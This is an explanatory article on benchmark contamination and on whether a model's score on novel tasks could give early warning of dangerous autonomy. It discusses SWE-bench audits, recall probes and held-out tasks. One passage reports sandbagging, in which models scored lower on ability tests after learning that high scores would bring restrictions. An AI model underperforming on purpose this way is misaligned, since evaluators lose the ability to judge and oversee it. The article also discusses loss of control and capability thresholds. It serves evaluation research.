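# The gap between familiar and novel tasks as an early signal of dangerous AI capability

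## What is the gap between familiar and novel tasks, and why might it warn of danger?

AI models tend to score higher on tasks that resemble their training data than on tasks they cannot have seen. This difference, the familiar-novel gap, is mainly a measurement problem, because a model that remembers an answer looks more able than it is. It may also matter for AI safety, because a model that can only repeat what it has seen should be less dangerous when left to act alone than one that can work out what to do in a new situation. If so, the gap, or just the score on unseen tasks, might warn of dangerous abilities earlier or more reliably than standard tests do. There is evidence for and against this hypothesis.

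### Tests, agents and leaked answers

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, with fixed tasks and scoring. Designers often intend the tasks to represent real-world use, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a command line. Given a bug report, an agent can open the project's files, change them, run the program, read the error message and try again. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, budget and instructions, and it can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of bug-fixing tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

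Companies train models on very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks can also be found. The training data may therefore contain test questions, their answers or discussion of them, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a contaminated model to a student who receives the questions before an exam. The student may well know the subject, but the mark no longer shows whether they do.

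The two main remedies are held-out tasks, which test makers keep from the public so that developers cannot train on them, and new tasks written from scratch. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, uses 113 new tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that their solutions were never added to the public software projects that the tasks concern.

A familiar task is one whose answer, or something close to it, probably appeared in the model's training data. A novel task is one whose answer was not available in training and whose solution the model cannot simply recall. Many tasks fall in between. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split a reasoning benchmark called MuSR in half and trained the model Olmo 3 on one half, or on reworded versions of it. Accuracy rose by about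 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the untrained half. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, but this is a weak check because Olmo 3 had scored near chance there from the start. Comparing the two halves of MuSR would have shown no gap, even though both scores were inflated by about 20 points, so keeping a task secret does not by itself make it novel.

Novel tasks also become familiar over time. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, examined a version of DeepSWE from June 2026. By November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) already treated DeepSWE's tasks as familiar. On 89 of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code.

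### Danger from a model working alone

Autonomy-relevant risk is danger from a model acting at length without human help, for example by automating AI research, running cyberattacks or sabotaging work. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with enormous sacrifice, or not at all. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for this: the system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found mixed evidence for some of the relevant properties. The gap between familiar and novel tasks bears only on ability, so a model could handle every new problem well and still have no tendency to do harm.

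Developers manage dangerous abilities partly through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain them, although the Frontier Model Forum concedes in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research, which the company's models can reach by becoming able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

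Novelty should matter when testing a model's ability to do research, since open research problems have no published answer to remember. Yet developers have tracked autonomy partly with very familiar tasks. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects, as one measure of a model's autonomy, while warning that models had probably seen the tasks in training. If so, OpenAI was partly measuring memory. However, much harmful work is routine, and a model that remembers enough techniques may not need to be original to do it.

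### What a raw gap contains

The simplest way to measure the gap is to subtract one score from the other:

raw gap = familiar score − novel score

The result mixes four things:

raw gap = benefit from recall + difference in difficulty + difference in grading + noise

Each part of the gap is positive when it favors the familiar tasks, and only the benefit from recall is of interest. That benefit equals the model's score on the familiar tasks minus the score it would have reached on the same tasks if its training had contained neither them nor their close relatives. Nobody can observe that second score for a finished commercial model, so researchers have to estimate the benefit by matching the two sets of tasks until the other parts of the gap are small. Treating the gap as a sum of separate parts is also a simplification, because recall probably helps most on tasks the model could not otherwise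 solve, which makes its benefit depend on difficulty.

Novel tasks are often harder for reasons other than novelty. A coding task usually comes with a gold patch, the code change used as the reference answer. The average gold patch changes 13.3 lines in SWE-bench Verified and 730.2 lines in DeepSWE, according to *SWE-Touch* (2026). A model with no memory of either benchmark would surely do worse on DeepSWE. Novel tasks can also be easier. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents short exercises, such as sorting a list of integers, in obscure programming languages. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 99.7% of them, against a reported 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Its raw gap, the familiar score minus the novel score, is therefore minus 21.5 points, but that doesn't mean unfamiliarity helped it.

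Grading can distort the comparison just as badly. SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, SWE-bench, that often failed correct work. When OpenAI had software developers check 1,699 of the older tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. To pass one task, about a setting that the software ignored, an agent had to produce a warning message in exact words that the task never mentioned. DeepSWE has hand-written checkers that, according to *TestJack*, are meant to accept any program with the requested behavior. If the familiar test is graded more strictly, the familiar score is lower and the raw gap is too small. Worse, strict grading can reward recall, because a model that has seen the required wording can pass a task that an equally able model would fail without it.

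OpenAI's analysis can also be used to separate the effects of task difficulty and grading. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2% after the clean-up. The cleaned set had a larger share of easy tasks, which could explain some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which an easier mix of tasks cannot explain.

The gap is also noisy when benchmarks are small. Sharma and colleagues gave each agent 80 problems per language, and a score of 80% on a set that size has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about 14 points (the square root of 10² + 10²). A gap of 8 points falls well within that margin, so it is not good evidence of a real difference.

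Altering copies of existing tasks is one of the better ways to match familiar tasks with novel ones. The Kimi K3.1 Pro comparison kept the harness and software projects the same, so its 15.8-point drop is easier to interpret than most. Some of the changes may still have made the tasks harder.

### Two invented models

Suppose that two models, A and B, take both kinds of test. The scores are invented.

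| Model | Familiar tasks | Novel tasks | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 5 |

On a standard benchmark of familiar tasks, A scores 10 points higher than B, but on the novel test B scores 20 points higher. A safety team with only the standard benchmark would watch A more closely, which would be the wrong choice if dangerous autonomy depends on handling new problems.

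Recall may not explain all of A's 35-point gap, because B's 5-point gap could simply reflect a slightly harder novel set. If the extra difficulty and any difference in grading affect both models' scores equally, subtracting B's gap from A's cancels those effects, and recall accounts for about 30 more points of A's gap than of B's. That is a strong assumption, because harder tasks may well lower one model's score more than the other's. With 100 separate tasks in each set, the 30-point difference also has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. B's lead on the novel tasks would be outside its margin of about 14 points, but A's lead on the familiar tasks would be within its margin of about 12.

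Rankings do change like this in practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares four base models, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average over 20 benchmarks, at 85.17. The researchers then removed credit for any test item that a model could reproduce word for word, along with its answer, when the item wasn't in its prompt. ERNIE's average fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four. Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.3 points and moved into first place.

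Zero credit is a harsh rule, though. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it lowers ERNIE's score from 100 to 3.66. The original 100 means that ERNIE also solved the few problems with no detected leak, which would be unlikely if it could do almost nothing without memory. The adjusted figures are better read as what remains after removing every suspect point than as an estimate of how ERNIE would do on novel tasks. The true order of the four models could differ from both the original and the adjusted rankings.

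### Two claims that people run together

Scores like these could serve as a warning in two ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The novel-score claim is that a model's score on novel tasks predicts danger better than its score on familiar tasks. On this view, B is more worrying because it scores 65 on novel tasks and the other model scores 45, and the size of the gap doesn't matter.

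The shrinking-gap claim is that when the gap between performance on familiar and novel tasks narrows from one model to the next, the narrowing is itself a warning, because it shows that skill is becoming general.

The size of the gap and the ability to handle new problems can easily change independently. Suppose model A scores 80 on familiar tasks and 45 on novel ones. If its developer strips leaked answers out of the training data, the next version might score 50 and 45. The gap falls from 35 to 5, but the model has gained no new ability. If the next version instead scores 95 and 60, the gap is still 35, but the ability to handle new problems has risen by a third. A very weak model that scores 5 on everything also has no gap. And once the familiar score gets close to 100, the gap tends to narrow because only the novel score has much room to rise.

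The claim that a shrinking gap signals danger also has a logical problem. Someone who already knows a model's score on novel tasks learns only its score on familiar tasks from the gap. If two models both score 65 on novel tasks, but one scores 70 on familiar tasks and the other 90, the claim implies that the first is more worrying because its gap is smaller. Yet the second does equally well on novel tasks and remembers more.

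The claim makes more sense as a forecast. If two models have the same novel score, the one that relies less on recall might improve faster on new problems later. Checking this would require scores from several generations of models. The novel-score claim is easier to check, because that requires only a group of models, both scores for each, and some outcome outside the tests to compare them with. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts such an outcome.

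### What a large gap can mean

A safety team that saw A's scores of 80 and 45 might worry less, concluding that the benchmark overstates what A can do. People usually draw this lesson from contamination. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises treating results on public benchmarks as an upper bound, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes contamination as inflation that makes reported scores diverge from real progress.

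But the upper-bound rule is safe only if contamination is the test's only flaw. Answers on the public web raised SWE-bench scores, while unfair tests lowered them. A weak harness also lowers scores, and so can the model itself. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse on tests of ability after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions, a behavior known as sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. A large gap can therefore be a sign that the familiar score depends heavily on something other than skill and could be too high or too low.

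Both readings can be right about A. Recall probably inflated its score of 80 on familiar tasks, and its 45 on novel tasks might rise to 60 with a better harness. None of this is evidence that A has a concealed dangerous ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the limits of testing leave people uncertain about what a system can do, and that this uncertainty is not proof of a hidden danger.

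### What "early" would require

An early signal must change before the dangerous ability appears in use, with enough time left for people to act. Google DeepMind's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), applies a version of this idea by planning "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. A model that crosses that threshold may reach the critical level before the company runs the tests again. The lead time has to cover the interval between tests plus the time needed to put safeguards in place. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that the length of task that agents can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the length would grow by about 80% between tests for a developer that tests every six months.

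An earlier warning may also be less reliable. If a model memorizes answers before it develops general skill, its score on familiar tasks rises first. The standard benchmark then gives the earlier warning, but it also raises false alarms about models like A. The score on novel tasks can give the earlier warning only where the familiar score has stopped moving, as happened with Sharma and colleagues' six agents, which were within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but spanned 88.4 points on the obscure languages.

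Time may already be running out to get early warning of some dangers. The Singapore Consensus describes frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. A signal that starts to change only now would come late for that ability, but researchers can still check whether scores on novel tasks rose before the ability appeared.

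## How can anyone tell that a model has seen a test before?

Comparing familiar tasks with novel ones requires knowing which are which. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Much of it concerns SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that OpenAI once used as a measure of autonomy and stopped reporting in February 2026.

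### A bug report, old code and hidden tests

Each task starts from a real bug report (an "issue") on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone has already fixed the bug, and the fix came with tests. The benchmark gives the agent the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix. The agent can edit the files freely, but it never sees the tests.

To succeed, an agent has to pass every test in two groups. The tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so an agent that passes them has presumably fixed the bug. The tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and they detect whether the agent has broken something else.

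These tests are a weak point because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions. In its 2024 clean-up, OpenAI tried to deal with this by having three developers from a pool of 93 review each task. It dropped any task in which at least one of them found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the candidates. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. Most are small. The developers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 more than an hour.

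### The February 2026 audit

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct work over implementation details. For example, the tests for one task on Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with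 a differently named function fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task did not ask for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. Still, the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that. The audit could also have missed some flawed tasks. If o3 had memorized a detail that an unfair test required, it would have solved that task reliably, and the reviewers would not have looked at it.

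### The `edit_only` parameter

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score on a 500-task benchmark. OpenAI's example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. To pass the tests, an agent has to add a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. An agent with only the issue and the old code would have little reason to pick that name.

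In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and inferred that the code it was given might predate the change. It then decided to implement the parameter because it expected the hidden tests to check for new behavior.

OpenAI concluded that models that have seen the problems are more likely to succeed because they know details they need to pass the underspecified tests. If the tests are fair, remembering the fix may only save a capable model some work.

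The case is less clear as evidence of cheating because GPT-5.2 seems to have memorized Django's release notes, not the benchmark. A professional Django developer might remember them too, and the knowledge would be useful at work. But this knowledge distorts the score because the benchmark resets the project to an earlier date and treats the next version as unknown.

### What the models could recite

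To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the other model, and could change the instructions, give hints or write the opening words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the other model had revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could leak them, another judge checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples that the company published.

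All three models reproduced material from the gold patches, but some examples are more convincing than others. Given only a Django task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the issue and the whole gold patch, including the correct line numbers and the new rule for valid usernames. It is hard to see how it could have done this without having seen the task or the fix. GPT-5.2 also received a hint that a function shouldn't query the database "when username is None". It produced the exact fix, which makes the function stop early if either the username or the password is missing, but the hint gives away about half of that.

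Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word, so it had clearly memorized Astropy's old source code. It is harder to say whether it had also memorized the fix. The gold patch (the reference fix) only deletes those lines, and the question had already described what the fix was meant to stop.

OpenAI published examples but no count of how many tasks each model could recite. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the scale in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They showed models a task's identifier and a small part of the issue, then revealed the rest piece by piece, while human experts compared each reply with the hidden answer. Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced pieces of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases in which the model only named the right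 file or function, which a model that knows Django well could sometimes guess.

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026).

### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination, and for GPT-4 a shared run of 50 characters. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports a search for near-duplicates of 83 software benchmarks. Average leakage was 4.8% for Python, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. The same research found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model, as Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan note in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025).

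A full copy of a task in the training data is about the strongest evidence that a model has seen it. Shorter matches can mislead, because two different multiple-choice questions may share the same set of answers. The bigger problem is that text searches can miss reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model paraphrase test questions until searches for overlapping text no longer found them. They then trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on the paraphrases. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 28.7% to 95.3%.

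Yang and colleagues proposed a better search. It turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, retrieves the training items closest to each test question, and asks a strong language model whether any of them is the same problem. Spiesberger and colleagues did something similar with the public training data of Olmo 3. They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a CodeForces set of competitive programming tasks. The best standard filter they tried removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.27% of the MBPP ones.

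Even rare equivalents can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that equivalents made up about 4 in every 10,000 training items. When they mixed reworded questions from the reasoning benchmark MuSR into training at that rate, scores on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points.

### Testing recall from the outside

Without the training data, researchers can only probe the model. A correct answer is stronger evidence that the model has seen a test when the prompt contains less information, which is why Gemini's recital from an identifier is so telling. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models somewhat more information, showing each one the lines of code just before a bug and asking it to continue. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%.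 Some of these passages may have been short enough to guess.

Researchers need a baseline for how often a model would give the right answer without having seen the task. Liang and colleagues looked for one in similar code outside the benchmark. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, with no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 was right 76% of the time. On 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, it was right 55% of the time. Some issues mention the file, but after Liang and colleagues removed those, o3 was still right more often on SWE-bench Verified (70%) than on the other tasks (47%).

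So a model that knows popular projects can often name the right file anyway, and only the extra 23 points are suspicious. Those points could still come from knowing Django and the benchmark's other projects unusually well. To check, Liang and colleagues collected 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects. On the 160 that don't mention the file, o3 was right 50% of the time, close to its 47% on the outside projects. This suggests that it remembered the benchmark's tasks in particular. The comparison is imperfect because newer bugs may be in files the model has never seen.

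Prathifkumar and colleagues found a much larger difference when they asked for every file that the fix changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named them all in 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in only 12.2% of tasks from five other popular Python projects. However, they did not match the tasks by number of files changed, and naming every file is harder when there are more of them. When one correct file was enough, the gap was much smaller but still large, at 72.8% versus 43%.

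### New twins of old tests

Recall probes measure exposure, but not how many points it adds to a model's score. To measure that, researchers have written new versions of old tests, matching the originals as closely as they can. A model that scores higher on the original than on the new version probably benefited from having seen the original.

Zhang, Da and colleagues made such a twin for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people, with about the same number of steps and the same size of answers as the originals. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly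 easier. Two models older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the twin test, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that had overfitted could do more than repeat memorized answers. Microsoft's small model Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) did the same for part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The twin had to pass four checks: older models had to score about the same on both sets, the questions had to be similar in meaning, and both people and a trained classifier had to be unable to tell the sets apart. Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version.

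Passing those checks does not prove that the two sets are equally difficult. The difficulty check had margins of error of 7 to 8 points for two of its three models, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It also had to use models from before TruthfulQA's release, which were much weaker than the models suspected of having seen the test. A difference in difficulty probably can't explain a 16-point gap, but it might explain a 5-point one.

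A twin for coding agents would take much more work to make. Someone would have to create hundreds of new bugs in large projects and match them to the old ones in difficulty, clarity and test quality.

### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

A simpler method is to compare tasks by date. A model's training data stops at a cutoff date, so the model cannot have memorized the fix for a bug that nobody had reported by then. SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds recent GitHub issues, makes this comparison easy.

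A drop in scores after the training cutoff is also easy to misread, because tasks from different months differ in other ways. Prathifkumar and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-rebench tasks from January and September 2025, this time giving it the project's list of files. It named every file to be changed in 44% of the January tasks and 22% of the September ones. Both sets date from after the model's cutoff, which the researchers give as November 2024, so memory of the fixes cannot explain the difference. The samples were small (109 and 50 tasks), and the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. But if the January tasks had come from before the cutoff, the same drop would have looked like strong evidence of contamination.

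A recent date doesn't make a task entirely novel either. The fix for a new Django bug, for example, may closely resemble the fix for an older one.

### Why recalling an answer doesn't mean needing it

A model that can recite a fix may also be able to work it out. Chen and colleagues tested this by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified while keeping the bugs and tests the same. They reworded the issues, reordered the code within files, rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did, and renamed the project's files, functions and classes. For instance, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

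| Model | Original score (%) | Disguised score (%) | Drop (points) | Extra actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 | 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 | 116 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 | 81 |

Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, which may be why it lost the most. It still kept about three quarters of its original score. Renaming caused most of the loss: by itself, it lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by 2 points at most. Chen and colleagues broke down two models' actions by type and found that more than 80% of the extra work went into finding the way around the project. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

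These drops are only a rough estimate of how much memory helped. The estimate would be too low if a model still recognized a famous bug under new names, and too high if the disguise made the code harder to understand. Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself added difficulty by using 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model scored 17.27% with and without it. But if the model had lost the same share of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, its score would have fallen by only about four points, which could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 110. The number of actions the model took is more persuasive evidence, since the disguise raised it by 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on the old ones.

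Prathifkumar and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Once Claude 3.5 Sonnet could see the list of files, as a coding agent normally can, it named at least one correct file in 83.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 87.2% of the January 2025 tasks. It no longer did better on the familiar tasks, at least on this easier measure.

The math results also fit. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that the leading models did well on GSM1k because they can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them than because their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Across all models, those more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have a larger drop in score on GSM1k, but the relationship was loose (a squared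 rank correlation of 0.36). Haimes and colleagues had recall rates for only three models, and the one that recalled the most, Mistral 7B, had the least inflated score.

### Why a failed probe doesn't make a task novel

The opposite mistake is to treat a task as novel because the model can't recite it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task because a single question can miss what a different prompt would bring out. Some kinds of exposure also leave the model with nothing to recite. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on a Chinese translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model's score rose from 54.8% to 80.9%, but a probe for the English wording could easily have found nothing.

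Training on similar tasks is even harder to detect. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the MBPP problems, its score rose by about 2 points on that half and by about 7 on the other half. This extra training included no version of the problems in the other half, so it added no answers to them that a probe could recover. General knowledge of a project can have a similar effect, as with `edit_only`. Even if every attempt to extract the gold patch for that task from GPT-5.2 had failed, the model could still have passed by remembering the release notes.

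A probe can therefore show that a task is familiar but can't prove that it is novel. Evidence of novelty has to come mainly from how and when someone wrote the task, and who has had access to the solution since.

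## How are unseen coding tests built, and how far do scores fall on them?

Test makers have three main ways to keep a model from seeing a test in advance. They can collect tasks newer than the model's training data, keep tasks private, or write original tasks with no published solutions. Vrdoljak and colleagues use this division in their review of coding benchmarks. Many benchmarks combine these methods because each one still allows some leaks.

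### Fresh tasks

SWE-rebench collects new tasks from GitHub issues, and LiveCodeBench collects them from programming contests. Both record when each task appeared, so evaluators can score a model on only those that appeared after its training cutoff. This takes little extra work, because people report bugs and hold contests anyway.

A new task often stays unseen for only one generation of models. A bug fix from March is new to a model whose training data ends in February, but the model's successor may have trained on it. To compare the two fairly, an evaluator has to run both on tasks newer than both models' training data, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the older model. Reusing the older model's published score is risky, since tasks from different months can differ a lot in difficulty. Fresh GitHub tasks can also have the same kind of unfair tests as SWE-bench.

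### Private tasks and the developer's servers

A private task stays novel as long as nobody leaks it, but private tasks are hard to get. The benchmark in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from other companies and has only ten tasks. Outsiders also can't check whether private tasks and their tests are any good.

Testing a commercial model usually means sending much of the private task to the developer or cloud provider whose servers run the model. These servers receive the instructions, the files the agent opens, the output of its commands and the code it writes. They don't receive the hidden tests or the reference solution, as long as the evaluator keeps these out of the agent's reach. But if the agent succeeds, the logs contain a working solution.

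A contract can forbid the developer to keep the logs or train on them, but outsiders cannot check whether the developer complies. The surest way to prevent this leak is to run the model on the evaluator's own machines, which is possible only if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

### Canary strings and encryption

A canary string is a long random code that a test maker puts in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on one of the files. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a public set of coding and office tasks from the Chinese company Tencent, offers canary strings for detecting such training.

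Canary strings work only if developers choose to look for them. They tend to disappear when people copy a question into a blog post or discuss its answer, and a model can learn from a file without memorizing the string in it. A model's failure to complete the string is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the question.

Encryption needs less cooperation. The test maker publishes the questions encrypted and supplies the key separately, so programs that collect web pages for training get only meaningless characters. This works until someone posts an unencrypted copy. It doesn't keep the questions off the developer's servers, because the evaluator has to decrypt a task before a model can attempt it. An agent with internet access might also find the key.

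Neither method helps if the answer was public before the test existed. Tencent's benchmark is an example, because 34 of its 80 coding tasks come from real changes to open-source projects. Its makers rewrote each change as a short, informal request, so a web search for the wording won't find the original discussion. They acknowledge that a model may still have seen the original code. They publish everything, including the reference solutions, and plan to replace the tasks periodically.

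### What is in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, has both public and private tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects:

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale keeps the tasks private and publishes no scores |
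| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private projects | Scale keeps the tasks private but publishes scores |

As in SWE-bench, each task starts from a real code change and its tests, but the changes are larger. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changing only one or two lines.

Experts also rewrote the task descriptions and added requirements, including any names the tests depend on. For a task like the Django one in SWE-bench Verified, they would tell the agent to name its parameter `edit_only`. Removing only these additions lowered GPT-5's score on the public tasks from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, a drop of about two thirds for each model.

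### The copyleft argument

All the open-source projects in SWE-bench Pro use copyleft licenses such as the GPL. These licenses let anyone use and change the code, but they require anyone who distributes a program containing it to release that program's source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this requirement is a legal barrier to using the code in commercial training data, so models are unlikely to have been trained on it.

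This is a weak argument. A license sets conditions on what people do with code, but it doesn't stop a program from copying the code off a public website. Whether training a model on copyleft code triggers those conditions is also legally disputed, and a developer that thinks it doesn't has little reason to filter the code out. Deng and colleagues reason from the licenses and don't support their argument with a search of training data or a recall probe.

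Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in a later paper, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which presents a repaired version of the public tasks. They acknowledge that the projects and their fixes are older than the models they tested. Their safeguards stop agents from looking up a fix during the test, but not from remembering it. The public tasks have also been available for download since September 2025, so newer models could have been trained on them directly.

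### Scores on the startups' code

The startups' code was never public, so no license argument is needed. Deng and colleagues tested several models on both the public and the commercial tasks, using the same harness and a limit of 50 turns per task. "High" and "medium" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
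| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

Every model did worse on the private code. Claude Opus 4.1 moved from third place to first, and Gemini overtook Claude Sonnet 4, but with 276 tasks, their leads of 2.1 points and 1.0 point could easily be due to chance. All the models in the table are proprietary, so some of the startups' code has presumably passed through the model developers' servers.

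Scale has since added newer models. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, copied the commercial leaderboard in September 2026, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives the public one. Four models have scores on both from the same newer harness, mini-swe-agent:

| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
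| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 |

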